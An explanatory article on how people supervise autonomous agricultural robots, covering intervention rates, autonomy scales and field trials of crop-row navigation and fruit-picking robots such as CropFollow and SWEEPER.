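# Human supervision of autonomous field robots in agriculture

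## What field robots do and why they still need people

A field robot is a mobile machine that does crop work outdoors or in a greenhouse without a person driving it. Farmers and researchers now use field robots to hoe, spray, sample soil, photograph plants and pick fruit. The robots still stop, stray or make mistakes when conditions differ from those their designers planned for, and a person then has to fix the problem. The time this takes matters as much as how well the robot drives, because a robot that needs constant supervision still occupies one worker, just as a tractor does.

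### The machines

Driverless tractors are the field robots most similar to machines farms already own. Many ordinary tractors steer themselves by satellite while the driver stays in the cab and watches the implement behind. *Implementing a digital twin for flexible operation of agricultural robotics* (van Evert, Bresilla and colleagues, 2024) lists a driverless Kubota tractor on sale in Japan for rice growing, and kits that turn an ordinary tractor into a robot. *Field robots for precision agriculture* (Comparetti, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2025) reports that John Deere, Case IH and other large makers had also built driverless tractors, although they had no plans to sell them because the law was too incomplete, especially in Europe.

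Weeding and spraying attract robot builders because the work must be repeated so often. In the French vineyards that van Evert and colleagues describe, mechanical weeding takes five to seven passes a year and costs €800 a hectare with a tractor driver. Greek table grapes can need 30 sprayings in a season. The machines vary widely in size. The tracked Agreenculture robot in the vineyards weighs 800 kg, while Robotti, a Danish machine that hoes sugar beet and pumpkins in the same project's Dutch fields, weighs over three tonnes and has two diesel engines.

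Scouting robots carry instruments instead of tools. Most photograph or scan the crop, and some bring back samples. *Towards Autonomous In-situ Soil Sampling and Mapping in Large-Scale Agricultural Environments* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that drives to chosen points in a pasture, drills 200 mm down and returns with about 50 g of soil.

Picking robots have the hardest job. A picker has to find a ripe fruit among leaves, reach it, detach it and put it down without bruising it, while a sprayer does not have to touch the plant and a hoe only has to destroy the weeds it touches.

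All these machines do less on their own than the word "robot" suggests. According to van Evert and colleagues, commercial vehicles in 2024 could follow a crop row, turn at the end and come back along the next one, but people had to bring them to the field and point them in the right direction. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still puts commercial farm robots at the "primitive" level of its scale. Carbon Robotics says its laser weeders work in 15 countries, but each machine does only one job. In every domain the paper covers, from farms to robotaxis, developers who disclose what happens when a robot cannot cope say that a person takes over. In the UK-RAS Network's *Agricultural Robotics* (2018), British researchers expected people and robots to share farm work "for the foreseeable future", and so far this has proved correct.

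### Why a field is harder than a factory

Factory robots do well partly because engineers arrange the factory around them, with parts arriving in a known position, a flat floor and constant lighting. Bechar and Vigneault (2016) therefore classify robot applications by whether the surroundings are structured, meaning known and stable, and whether the objects the robot handles are structured. In a car plant, both are. In an operating theatre, only the surroundings are structured, because patients' bodies differ. When a robot services standard equipment on the seabed, only the objects are structured. In farming, neither is, because the ground, light and vegetation keep changing and every plant has its own shape. Bechar and Vitner had earlier measured how much objects vary by comparing product weights. The standard deviation was between 1% and 5% of the mean for metal, plastic and rubber goods,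 and 34% for flower cuttings.

Orchards are somewhat more structured than this classification suggests. *FlowRow* (2026), which presents a navigation method for row crops, treats orchards, vineyards and greenhouses as semi-structured because the crop stands in rows, with corridors between them and headlands (strips for turning) at the ends. Many navigation systems use this layout by following a path computed in advance from the known shape of the field, but such a path doesn't account for recent obstacles such as a fallen branch.

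Weather, growing plants and anything that wanders into the field can disrupt a robot's work. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a review of robots whose movements come from an AI model fed with camera images and written instructions, lists direct sun, shadow, rain, dust, mud, changing terrain and degraded sensors among the difficulties of working outdoors. In the maize trials of *LeCropFollow* (2026), dense leaves low on the flowering crop often blocked the sensors. The developers sorted failures into perception failures and physical ones, such as those caused by terrain, wheel control or a bad starting position. Their new method had 29 perception failures, against 70 for the older methods in the comparison. Yet collisions per run hardly fell, from 5.3 with the better of the older methods to 5.1, which suggests that better perception alone is not enough to get a robot down a row.

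Nguyen and colleagues tested their soil-sampling robot on five hectares of pasture in New South Wales and ran into ordinary difficulties. They used online maps to pick 30 sampling points away from trees, buildings and steep slopes. Even so, the robot met a steep slope under dense grass between the 24th and 25th points, and a person had to take over driving. They also warn that obstacle detection can fail to distinguish a log or a wire fence from its background. They add that robots have to avoid water pipes and sprinklers whose locations aren't recorded, and that the usual navigation methods don't account for livestock.

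Field robots also depend on signals that can fail. Centimetre-accurate satellite positioning needs a clear view of the sky and a correction signal from a base station, and hills or a closed canopy can block either one. A robot may still be able to drive when the mobile network is weak, but its alerts won't reach the person who would help it.

Engineers call a system brittle when it works well in the conditions it was designed for but fails abruptly outside them. Field robots are brittle because their designers can list only some of the conditions that will occur on a farm. Bechar and Vigneault proposed keeping a person in the system to address this. Their argument is often accompanied by a rule of thumb that about 80% of a task is easy to automate and the remaining 20% is difficult, so the machine should do only the easy part. The difficult part would need elaborate sensing and software,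 which rarely pay for themselves when produce prices are low and the season is short, but a person can do it with ordinary judgement. *Human-robot collaboration in agricultural robots* (2019) makes a similar case for semi-autonomous work.

The difficult fifth of the work comes up in small pieces throughout the day, without warning, so somebody has to be available whenever it does. van Evert and colleagues concluded that farms save much less labour than they expect to because people so often have to check the robots and free them when they get stuck.

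### Three ways to fail

Brittleness shows itself in three ways, and they call for quite different kinds of help.

A needless stop, or false alarm, happens when the robot halts for something harmless, such as a tall weed, a shadow or a cloud of dust. A person who can see the scene can dismiss the alert in seconds, but the robot stands idle until then.

In a stranded stop, the robot correctly halts but cannot continue, for example because its tank is empty, the lane is too narrow, the soil is too wet, or a log lies across the row. A supervisor may be able to identify the problem on a screen without being able to fix it from there.

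A silent error is worse, because the robot's software registers no fault and it keeps doing the work wrongly without raising an alert. Van Evert and colleagues point out that farm robots generally have no mechanism to adjust or stop when weeds survive or the hoe is damaging the crop. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* gives the example of a robot that misidentifies plants and applies herbicide, pesticide or fertiliser in the wrong places, causing damage that may not show at first and builds up over time.

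Designers can often reduce needless stops by accepting more silent errors, or the reverse, but they cannot easily eliminate both. An obstacle detector typically produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the machine stops. If that threshold is low, the tractor stops for thistles, and if it is high, the tractor will eventually drive over something it should have stopped for. Suppose real obstacles turn up once in 20 hours of work and false alarms once an hour. Then 20 out of 21 stops are needless, and the supervisor gets used to pressing "continue".

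### Where a person can step in

Task allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does, which a machine does, and when that changes. The question predates farm robots. In 1951 a group of American psychologists under Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, compared what people and machines do better. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience, exercising judgement and reasoning from cases to general rules. They judged machines better in speed, force, routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing several things at once.

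Fitts's list came with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and parts of it have dated. It rated people better than machines at recognizing patterns, but laser weeders can now tell weeds from seedlings in changing light. In the same work, Fitts's group thought people were poor at monitoring a machine that seldom needs them, because they get bored, lose track of the situation and then have to take over at the worst moment. This still applies to people who supervise field robots that work well most of the day.

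Fitts's list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A machine might therefore do all its own sensing and steering but leave the choice of action to a person.

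A driverless tractor mowing between orchard rows at 5 km/h might come to an irrigation pipe that somebody moved overnight and left across the lane, half hidden in grass.

At the sensing stage, cameras and a laser scanner either detect the pipe or miss it. A person can help before the tractor sets out by walking the lane, marking pipes on the map or wiping the lens. Someone standing nearby may also notice the pipe directly, while someone watching a screen elsewhere sees only what the camera sends.

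Next the software has to classify the signal as a pipe, a stick or a shadow. A person can help with this by looking at a picture from the robot and replying quickly. But at 5 km/h the tractor covers about 14 metres in the ten seconds a remote person may take to reply, so it has to stop by itself before it sends the picture.

The next step is to decide whether the tractor should wait, drive over the pipe, lift the mower, or go round. The right choice may depend on facts that the tractor's sensors don't provide, such as whether the pipe is a soft drip line or a pressurised aluminium main, or whether the grower minds a wheel in the next row. A person can choose from options proposed by the software or veto the one it has selected.

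Last, the tractor acts. A person can steer it around the pipe from a distance, which is called teleoperation. If there is no room to go around, somebody has to walk over and pick up the pipe.

All three failures can happen in this scene. The tractor makes a needless stop if its software mistakes a shadow for a pipe. It makes a stranded stop if it correctly identifies a pipe but the lane has no way past. If it fails to detect a pipe, it crushes the pipe and keeps mowing, and the grower discovers the damage when a patch of trees starts dying.

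What a helper can do also depends on where they are. In on-site supervision, a person stays in or beside the field while the robot works. In remote supervision, a person elsewhere watches the robot or waits for alerts, using a screen, phone or control centre. A remote helper can assist with the first three stages and some of the fourth, but cannot do physical work such as lifting.

### Counting interventions

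An intervention is any act by which a person restores, corrects or overrides a robot, from dismissing an alert to walking out and freeing it. Research teams count interventions differently. In *WildOS* (2026), which tests an outdoor robot that searches for objects, an intervention begins once the robot has spent more than 60 seconds within a 10-metre radius without getting nearer to its goal. The operator then drives it about 5 metres and hands control back. If the operator has to stop the robot to prevent a collision, the run counts as a failure. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) merges all safety commands that fell within ten seconds of one another into a single intervention. The same hour of driving could produce quite different counts under these two rules, so an intervention rate (interventions per hour, kilometre or hectare) means little without the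 counting rule.

Girish Chowdhary and Chinmay Soman, co-founders of the robotics company EarthSense, and Katherine Driggs-Campbell created a scale of robot autonomy based on the time between interventions. *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, gives the intervals below for Levels 1 to 4 but none for Level 5. The Level 5 interval and the descriptions of the person's role follow No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy*.

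| Level | What the person does | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the robot throughout | Not applicable |
| 1 | Keeps the robot in sight | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Stays in the field, minding one or two robots | 1 hour |
| 3 | Oversees many robots; goes out for batteries, repairs and rescues | 8 hours |
| 4 | Need not be on site | 3 days |
| 5 | Rarely steps in; the robots improve from experience | More than 3 days |

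The scale is appealing because it describes a robot by how much human help it needs, regardless of its sensors. In an eight-hour day, Level 1 means 96 interventions, Level 2 means eight and Level 3 means one. These figures are targets and rough boundaries, not measurements, and the account in No-Till Farmer is slightly inconsistent about them. It describes Level 3 teams as coping with unusual cases for several days, yet allows no more than eight hours between interventions.

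The interval also omits much that a farmer would want to know, such as whether a rescue takes ten seconds or an hour. At Level 2 a person has to stay in the field and keep watch, so supervision can take up most of a working day even if the robot needs only eight short interventions. Supervision share, which is human supervision time as a percentage of the machine's working time in the field, can therefore be high where the intervention rate is low. Silent errors distort the interval further, because a robot that sprays the wrong plants all afternoon gets no interventions if nobody notices.

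### What each kind of evidence can answer

Field trials can show how often people intervene and why, but only for one machine in one crop, usually with the machine's own engineers present. To find out whether a particular way of dividing the work between people and robots is better, researchers need laboratory experiments, where they can change that division and keep everything else the same. However, these experiments use simpler tasks and often supervisors who have never farmed.

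Simulations are the affordable way to estimate how many robots one person could keep working, and the estimates depend on the failure rates and repair times the modeller assumes. Farm budget models take supervision time as an input and calculate how much of it a robot can require before a tractor and driver would be cheaper.

Reports from commercial use cover whole seasons of farmers using the machines, which trials seldom do, but manufacturers influence what is published. Accident records are the best source on rare and serious harm, but they give an accident rate only if someone also recorded how many hours the machines ran. Because so few driverless machines are in use, hazard analysis and supervision rules have to address accidents that have not happened yet.

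## Field trials of robots that drive through crops

Driving is the easiest part of a field robot's work to score, because the robot either reaches the end of the row or needs someone's help. Even so, results in trials have ranged from seven kilometres driven without help to about 11 metres between collisions. Differences between the fields seem to explain much of that range.

### Tractors with a supervisor

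*A System for Semi-Autonomous Tractor Operations* (Stentz, Dima and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that lets one supervisor run several driverless tractors. The supervisor first drives the routes so the system can record them, and software then assigns each tractor part of the route. When a tractor's sensors detect a person, an animal or another vehicle ahead, it stops and waits for the supervisor to send advice over a wireless link.

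Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Orchard Spraying* reports that a single tractor drove itself seven kilometres through a Florida orange grove, spraying water along the way, without human intervention. One run without intervention is compatible with a wide range of intervention rates. A machine that needs help every 2.3 km on average would still complete seven kilometres without help about one time in 20. The run also could not show whether one supervisor can keep up with several tractors, because only one tractor drove and it needed no help.

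Johnson, Naffin and colleagues (2009), in *Development and Implementation of a Team of Robotic Tractors*, put one person in charge of three tractors harvesting peat moss in a working bog. This team leader gave the tractors their missions and monitored them through a remote interface. The tractors completed more than 100 test missions in one season, including three tests of the complete system with its intended users.

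The tractors pulled vacuum harvesters, which suck up the dry top layer of peat and dump it on storage piles. *Peat Moss Harvesting*, from Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), describes what the machines had to detect. The piles change shape and position with every load, so a map could not locate them, and the software looked for continuous stretches of steep ground instead. Drainage ditches surround each field on three sides. The engineers mapped these by satellite positioning, but the software also looked for them in case the position was wrong. To find people and other vehicles, the software searched the laser data for anything dense, tall or hot above the ground.

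A peat bog is an easy place for a driverless tractor because it has open sky, few obstacles and no crop to run over. The number of missions measures how much the team used the system, and calculating an intervention rate would require the number of stops and the hours driven. The ratio of three tractors to one person was part of the design, so it is not evidence of how many tractors the team leader could have handled.

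The next trials were in orange groves. Fruit Growers News (2008) reported a plan to run a fleet of networked, unmanned tractors in the groves of Southern Gardens Citrus, one of Florida's largest growers. NREC and John Deere built the tractors for spraying and mowing, and NREC's *Specialty Crop Automation* describes how the grove's own staff monitored them remotely. Overhanging trees could block the satellite signal, so NREC also developed a backup that estimates the tractor's movement from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

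The orchard vehicles in *Robot Farmers* (Bergerman, Maeta and colleagues, 2015) used a laser scanner, sensors on the wheels and steering, and a landmark at each end of every tree row to navigate without satellites. Four vehicles drove more than 350 km in research and commercial orchards in Pennsylvania and Washington, 50 times the distance of the 2002 run. In the first year, only the university's engineers operated them. This is common in field trials and probably makes the results look better, because an engineer who knows the machine can often anticipate a fault and deal with it before the machine stops.

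### Why satellite positioning fails under leaves

Maize rows stand about 0.75 m apart, too close for a tractor to drive between them, and by midsummer the leaves close over the gap. Small robots can drive under the leaves and do jobs that a tractor or drone above the crop cannot, such as measuring individual stalks, weeding late in the season, or sowing a cover crop while the maize is still standing.

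A satellite receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive. Leaves and stems weaken those signals, and *Under Canopy Navigation for an Agricultural Rover* notes that they also cause multipath errors, in which a reflected signal travels further than a direct one and the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite. A base station's correction signal removes errors that the station and the robot share, such as atmospheric delays, but not errors from reflections around the robot. In a corridor 0.75 m wide, an error of 20 or 30 cm can put the robot among the stalks.

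The same job is much easier above the canopy. *Towards Autonomous Visual Navigation in Arable Fields* (2021) describes a robot that steered by camera through sugar beet, coriander, potatoes, beans and lemon balm. It followed several rows at once, so it could keep going when one of them was hard to see. Its path differed from a human driver's by 3.8 cm on average, about a tenth of the row spacing, and it crossed all five crops without manual intervention.

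Under the leaves, the older alternative to satellite navigation was a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever its beam hits. Software then fits a line through the points on each side and treats the lines as crop rows. Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues point out in *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* that the scanner registers a hanging leaf and a stalk in the same way, although the robot can push through the leaf and must not hit the stalk. Early in the season, the plants are shorter than the robot and the beam passes over them.

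### How CropFollow steers

In 2021 Sivakumar's group presented CropFollow, which replaces the $1,500 laser scanner with a $30 camera. They ran it on TerraSentia, a small four-wheeled robot made by EarthSense.

Each camera image goes through two neural networks. One estimates the robot's heading, which is its angle relative to the row. The other estimates the robot's position between the rows as the ratio d = dL / (dL + dR), where dL is the distance to the left row and dR the distance to the right row. If the rows are 0.75 m apart and d is 0.4, the robot is 30 cm from the left row and 45 cm from the right. On images not used in training, the average error was 2 degrees in heading and 0.04 in the ratio, or 3 cm at that row spacing.

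A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, then merges these estimates with readings from the wheels and an inertial sensor, so one bad image is less likely to make the robot swerve. A controller calculates a curve that would bring the robot back to the middle of the row, steers it along the first part, and then recalculates. The networks produce about 20 estimates a second, so at 0.6 m/s the robot gets a new one about every 3 cm.

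To train the networks, the group needed thousands of images labelled with the correct heading and position. People are bad at judging these numbers by eye, so the group asked them to draw the horizon and the crop rows on each image, and calculated the angles from the drawing. Where leaves hid the horizon, the labellers marked upright stalks. They labelled 25,296 images of maize this way. Networks trained only on early-season images did poorly on late-season ones, and vice versa, so the crop changes enough in one summer to take a system outside the conditions it was built for.

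### What 485 metres per intervention means

Sivakumar and colleagues compared CropFollow with a laser-based system on the same 4.85 km of maize rows, and tested each with and without the inertial sensor. The 15 experiments covered different days, weather and growth stages, and the systems ran in random order. The robot drove at 0.6 m/s. They counted an intervention each time the robot crashed into the stalks and a person had to get it going again.

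With the inertial sensor, CropFollow needed 10 interventions, or one every 485 m. The laser system needed 13, or one every 286 m. The paper's summary gives both rates, but they cover different distances because the laser system could not run in the early-season rows. Its rate comes from 3.73 km of late-season driving. On those same rows, CropFollow needed seven interventions, or one every 532 m. The summary also mentions more than 25 km of field tests, which is the total for all the group's driving.

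The difference between seven and 13 interventions is weak evidence that one system is better, because two equally good systems would split 20 interventions at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The group reports a statistically significant gap, and there is a clear one between the versions without the inertial sensor, where the laser system needed 72 interventions and CropFollow needed eight. It is safer to conclude from the trial that CropFollow depended far less on the inertial sensor than the laser system did, and that it worked in young maize, where the laser system was useless.

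The group also drove one row five times with each system, again without the inertial sensor. CropFollow needed no interventions on any run, while the laser system needed 9, 17, 8, 7 and 19. The group had picked this row because the laser system had already failed there and CropFollow had not, so the difference is weak evidence about maize fields in general. The variation between the laser system's runs is more informative. The system needed more than twice as many interventions on some runs as on others, so a single run is a poor measure of how often it needs intervention.

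A single run without an intervention is also weak evidence of reliability. In another test, a version of CropFollow trained on only 100 images drove a 428 m row without an intervention. The group rightly warned against concluding that 100 images are enough, because a robot that averages one intervention every 485 m would complete such a row without help about 40% of the time.

Most of CropFollow's failures happened at large gaps in the crop row, which its training images did not include. Bumpy ground and leaves over the camera caused a few more. The laser system rarely failed at gaps because its designers had prepared it for them, but even slight obstruction by leaves could lead to an intervention. In a field with sharp curves, gaps and weeds, CropFollow needed three interventions in 600 m, and six without the inertial sensor.

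### Harder fields, shorter distances

The next version, CropFollow++, did better than CropFollow in a direct comparison, but both fell far short of 485 m. Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating CropFollow++*, ran each system for about 1.9 km in late-season fields where leaves often blocked the view. CropFollow had 33 collisions, or one every 58 m, and CropFollow++ had 13, or one every 146 m. A difference this large would occur by chance in only about one in 200 trials, so the improvement is probably real. But CropFollow's 58 m was only about a ninth of its late-season result from 2021.

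CropFollow++ locates three points in the image: the vanishing point, where the two rows seem to meet, and the points where the left and right rows reach the bottom edge. For each point, a neural network produces a heatmap, a grid showing how likely the point is to be in each cell, and the software picks the most likely cell. A sharp peak indicates high confidence, while a smear usually means that leaves are in the way. CropFollow had no such measure of confidence, so it could steer by a badly wrong estimate when the camera was blocked. The group also put CropFollow++ on several robots that sow cover crops under the canopy, and these drove 25 km in total.

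*LeCropFollow* tested CropFollow++ again in 2026, using the publicly released version of its network, in flowering maize on a Brazilian plantation, again with a TerraSentia robot. The robot drove each 74.6 m row at a target speed of 0.9 m/s, and after each collision a person put it back in the middle of the row at the point where it had failed. Over 12 runs, CropFollow++ averaged 5.3 collisions per row, or one every 14 m. CROW, a recent laser-based system, averaged 6.5, or one every 11 m. LeCropFollow's own system averaged 5.1, or one every 15 m, and its longest stretch without a collision was 38.9 m.

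LeCropFollow was designed to fix the failures at gaps. The paper argues that CropFollow++ discards useful information when it reduces each heatmap to its brightest cell. In a gap the heatmap spreads out, but the steering software still receives one exact point, with no indication of the uncertainty, and follows it into the next row. LeCropFollow keeps the whole heatmap. It also has a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from a given steering command. Before each move, the software tries out a few hundred short sequences of commands in this model and blends the best of them. It learned to do this in a simulation where coloured cylinders stood in for plants, and went into the field without further training.

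Developers tested several navigation systems on a row with 8.7 m of plants missing on the left side, driving it 15 times with each system. CropFollow++ got past the gap without a collision once, CROW eight times, and LeCropFollow 14 times, mostly by making small steering corrections until the row began again. When the developers removed only LeCropFollow's planning step, the robot did worse than with any other system in the test.

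On ordinary rows, the new method barely reduced collisions because rough ground and fallen stalks still pushed the robot off course. The paper attributes about half of CropFollow++'s failures in its original trials to gaps and similar irregularities. Eliminating those failures would therefore only about double the distance the robot travels between rescues.

*AdaCropFollow*, a 2026 paper by Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues, attributes many of CropFollow++'s failures to fields that look different from its training images and describes a way to adapt the network on the robot itself. The robot collects 1,000 images in less than a minute of driving and keeps those in which the predicted row spacing is close to the known spacing. It then corrects the predictions to match the known spacing exactly and retrains part of the network on them, without human labelling. The group adapted a network trained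 on young maize to three late-season maize settings and an orchard, which considerably reduced its errors on recorded images. The group expects this improvement to carry over directly to driving, but the 2026 plantation trial gives some reason for caution, since many collisions there had physical causes.

### Interventions per hour and per hectare

Engineers like to report metres per intervention, while a farmer planning a day's work needs interventions per hour or per hectare. The conversion takes two more numbers, the robot's speed and the width of ground it covers on each pass:

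- interventions per hour = 3,600 × speed in m/s ÷ metres per intervention
- interventions per hectare = 10,000 ÷ (width in metres × metres per intervention)

CropFollow needed one intervention every 485 m, which at its speed of 0.6 m/s is one every 13.5 minutes. On the scale of autonomy by Chowdhary and colleagues, this is better than Level 1, which has five minutes between interventions, but well short of the hour that Level 2 requires. A hectare with rows 0.75 m apart contains 13,333 m of row, so driving all of it would take a little over six hours and about 27 interventions. At the intervention rate and target speed of the 2026 trial, a LeCropFollow robot would need an intervention every 16 seconds.

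The second formula, for interventions per hectare, does not include speed. A robot that drives twice as fast without failing more often per metre will need twice as many interventions per hour but the same number per hectare, so the hourly rate makes a slow robot look more reliable than it is. The rate per hectare depends heavily on working width. A machine that hoed a strip three metres wide and also went 485 m between interventions would need about seven per hectare instead of 27.

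Weeding multiplies the number of rescues because the robot has to drive the same rows repeatedly. The French vineyards that van Evert and colleagues described need five to seven weeding passes a year. If the vine rows are two metres apart, six passes over a hectare add up to 30 km of driving, and a robot that needed rescuing as often as CropFollow would need about 62 rescues per hectare each year. This figure is a minimum because it counts only driving failures, and a weeding robot also needs a person when the hoe clogs or when weeds survive the pass.

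The labour these rates imply depends on how long each rescue takes. Sivakumar and colleagues put the typical length of a maize row in an 80-acre field at about 400 m. If the helper waits at the end of the row and the robot gets stuck halfway along on average, each rescue requires a 400 m round trip. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, and with a minute to set the robot straight, that takes nearly eight minutes. At 4.5 rescues per hour of driving, the helper spends about 34 minutes on rescues, a supervision share of 57%, most of it walking. The helper could avoid these trips by following the robot, but would then be busy for the whole hour.

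### Why the rates do not rank the robots

The table puts the under-canopy results side by side. The last column assumes rows 0.75 m apart and one pass along each.

| Trial | System | Field conditions | Metres per intervention | Interventions per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues, 2021 | CropFollow | Early and late season | 485 | 27 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, 2021 | CropFollow | Late season only | 532 | 25 |
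| Sivakumar and colleagues, 2021 | Laser-based system | Late season only | 286 | 47 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024 | CropFollow | Late season, view often blocked | 58 | 230 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024 | CropFollow++ | Late season, view often blocked | 146 | 90 |
| *LeCropFollow*, 2026 | CropFollow++ | Flowering, rough ground | 14 | 950 |
| *LeCropFollow*, 2026 | CROW (laser-based) | Flowering, rough ground | 11 | 1,160 |
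| *LeCropFollow*, 2026 | LeCropFollow | Flowering, rough ground | 15 | 910 |

In trials that ran two generations together, CropFollow++ clearly beat CropFollow on the same kind of rows, and LeCropFollow at least equalled CropFollow++. The metres column alone makes the oldest system look best and under-canopy navigation look steadily worse since 2021. It is a poor guide to which system is better, because CropFollow++ itself went about ten times as far between collisions in 2024 as it did in 2026.

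The LeCropFollow paper attributes the drop to uneven ground and dense leaves, and says researchers usually test in flatter, more uniform fields. If so, published rates depend partly on how easy a field the team chose. Growth stage does not reliably predict difficulty. In the 2026 trial, LeCropFollow did about as well among the stalks left after harvest, with 4.8 collisions per row, as in the leafy flowering crop. In 2021, CropFollow went further between interventions in late-season maize than in young maize, but there were only three interventions in the young crop, so the difference may well be due to chance.

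Speed probably explains less of the gap. The 2026 robots had a target speed of 0.9 m/s, and CropFollow remained stable at 1 m/s and began to weave only at 1.4 m/s. Row length may have had some effect, because a robot that starts a row at a bad angle often hits something in the first few metres, and 75 m rows involve more starts per kilometre than 400 m rows.

The under-canopy trials count nearly the same thing, a collision after which a person resets the robot, but the tractor trials cannot be compared with them on this measure. In the design of Stentz and colleagues, a tractor that stops for an animal and waits for the supervisor's advice is working as intended, yet the stop takes a person's time just as a rescue does. Brushing against leaves does not add to a maize robot's count. Collision counts also leave out turning at the headland, changing batteries and carrying the robot to the next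 field, which a farmer would have to do or pay for.

There is also little independent evidence. Girish Chowdhary, who co-founded EarthSense, is an author of the papers on all four camera-based systems, and EarthSense built the robot used in the 2021 and 2026 trials. The poor results of 2026 suggest that his co-authors are not hiding failures, but a trial by an unconnected group, on fields it chose before seeing the robot drive, would be stronger evidence than another comparison by the developers. The trial would also need to be long, because measuring a rate of one intervention every 485 m to within about 20% requires roughly 100 interventions. That means driving nearly 50 km, ten times the distance used to calculate CropFollow's headline figure.

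## Field trials of robots that pick fruit and vegetables

A picking robot that fails usually moves on to the next fruit, whereas a driving robot usually stops and somebody has to free it. People find the picking robot's failures later, as fruit left on the plant, lying on the ground or punctured in the bin, and can correct only some of them. Papers on picking trials therefore tend to report the share of fruit picked instead of an intervention rate. That share depends heavily on how people prepared the crop and which fruit they counted.

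### How errors multiply

To pick one fruit, a robot has to detect it, judge whether it is ripe, locate it in three dimensions, reach it, grasp it, detach it and put it down. A leaf can hide the fruit from the camera and a branch can block the arm. The gripper can push the fruit aside, fail to break the stalk, or drop the fruit on the way to the bin.

A fruit reaches the bin only if every step succeeds, so the overall success rate is the product of the steps' success rates, each measured on the fruit that got through the previous step. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the robot loses nearly a quarter of the fruit. Seven such steps give about 70%. To pick 95% of the fruit in five steps, a robot would need a success rate of about 99% at each step.

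In a Texas greenhouse trial reported in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026), a robot arm made 144 attempts to harvest hydroponic lettuce. It reached the cutting point 136 times, cut 124 plants, kept hold of 111 and released 108 into the basket. The four steps succeeded in 94%, 91%, 90% and 97% of the attempts that got that far, for an overall success rate of 75%. The movements the arm had learned in simulation worked well in the greenhouse, and most failures came later, when the blade and gripper touched the plant. The 144 attempts exclude any lettuce that the camera failed to find.

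Retrying a failed pick helps less than the robot's first-attempt success rate would suggest, because the leaf or branch that spoiled the first attempt is usually still there. If the second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, a robot with a 77% success rate would pick 95% of the fruit in two tries.

### SWEEPER and the pruned pepper crop

Arad, Balendonck and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot*, tested a robot called SWEEPER on 262 peppers in a commercial greenhouse over four weeks. SWEEPER is an industrial arm on a cart that drives itself along pipe rails. Its hand has a camera, a knife that cuts the stalk, and fingers that catch the falling pepper. A very bright, short flash overpowers the sunlight, so the robot can work by day or night.

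The paper's summary gives a success rate of 61% in the crop conditions that suited the robot best and 18% in the grower's current conditions. That comparison combines two changes to the crop, and the team tested only one of them. The developers had designed SWEEPER for peppers in single rows, but the greenhouse grew them in double rows. WUR's *SWEEPER, the sweet pepper harvesting robot*, a page from Wageningen University & Research, one of the partners, separates the two effects:

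| Share of ripe peppers picked | Double rows (tested) | Single rows (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crop | 18% | 29% |
| Pruned crop | 49% | 61% |

Pruning raised SWEEPER's measured success rate from 18% to 49%. *Autonomous Robotic Pepper Harvesting* (2024), which describes a later pepper robot, gives the underlying counts as 29 of 159 peppers and 51 of 104. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The success rate of SWEEPER's predecessor, CROPS, was similarly higher in a modified crop (33%) than in the ordinary one (6%).

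To prepare the crop, people removed most of the leaves that hid fruit and broke up clusters of peppers. Leaves caused two problems. SWEEPER skipped any pepper it could not see, and when it reached for one it could see, its hand sometimes pushed the plant stem away, so the knife could not reach the stalk. According to HortiDaily's *Sweeper robot shows promising results*, the robot abandoned the attempt when it lost sight of a pepper or could not reach a position, although it could have backed up and tried again.

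The pepper variety Sardinero did not suit the robot, although the team had expected its longer, more upright stalks to help. The knife sometimes slipped off the longer stalks, and the cutting point was harder to estimate on them because the software located only the body of the pepper. Breeding may still help, and the UK-RAS Network recommended breeding fruit that robots can easily see and pick, but the Sardinero result suggests that breeders should test varieties on a real robot early.

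SWEEPER took an average of 24 seconds to pick each pepper. About half of that was spent unloading the fruit (7.8 seconds) and moving the platform (4.7 seconds). In the laboratory, with the arm running faster, the developers reduced the time to 15 seconds. A person takes about six seconds, according to Kleis, who wrote about the project for Wageningen's magazine, and also picks the difficult peppers that the robot leaves behind.

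### Which fruit count

Kiwifruit should be easier to pick because the vines grow over pergolas. Most of the fruit hangs below a fairly flat canopy about 1.7 metres up, so a robot can drive underneath and reach upwards. Williams, Nejati and colleagues tested a four-armed robot in three New Zealand orchards (*Robotic Kiwifruit Harvesting using Machine Vision, Convolutional Neural Networks, and Robotic Arms*, 2017). They marked sections with tape and counted every fruit inside before the robot started.

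The robot harvested 51% of 1,456 kiwifruit. It left about a quarter on the vine and lost another quarter by dropping fruit it had picked or knocking down fruit it was not aiming for. A person can later pick the fruit left on the vine, but the grower cannot sell fruit that has fallen on the ground. The four arms together averaged 5.5 seconds per harvested fruit. Each arm therefore took about 22 seconds per fruit, which is close to SWEEPER's speed.

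*Improvements to and large‐scale evaluation of a robotic kiwifruit harvester* (2019) reports a follow-up trial on more than 12,000 kiwifruit, in which the picking time halved to 2.78 seconds per fruit. The robot picked 86.0% of the fruit within reach of its arms and 55.8% of all the fruit, so about 35% of the crop was out of reach. A grower deciding how many pickers to hire needs the rate for all the fruit, while the rate for reachable fruit is useful to an engineer improving the gripper.

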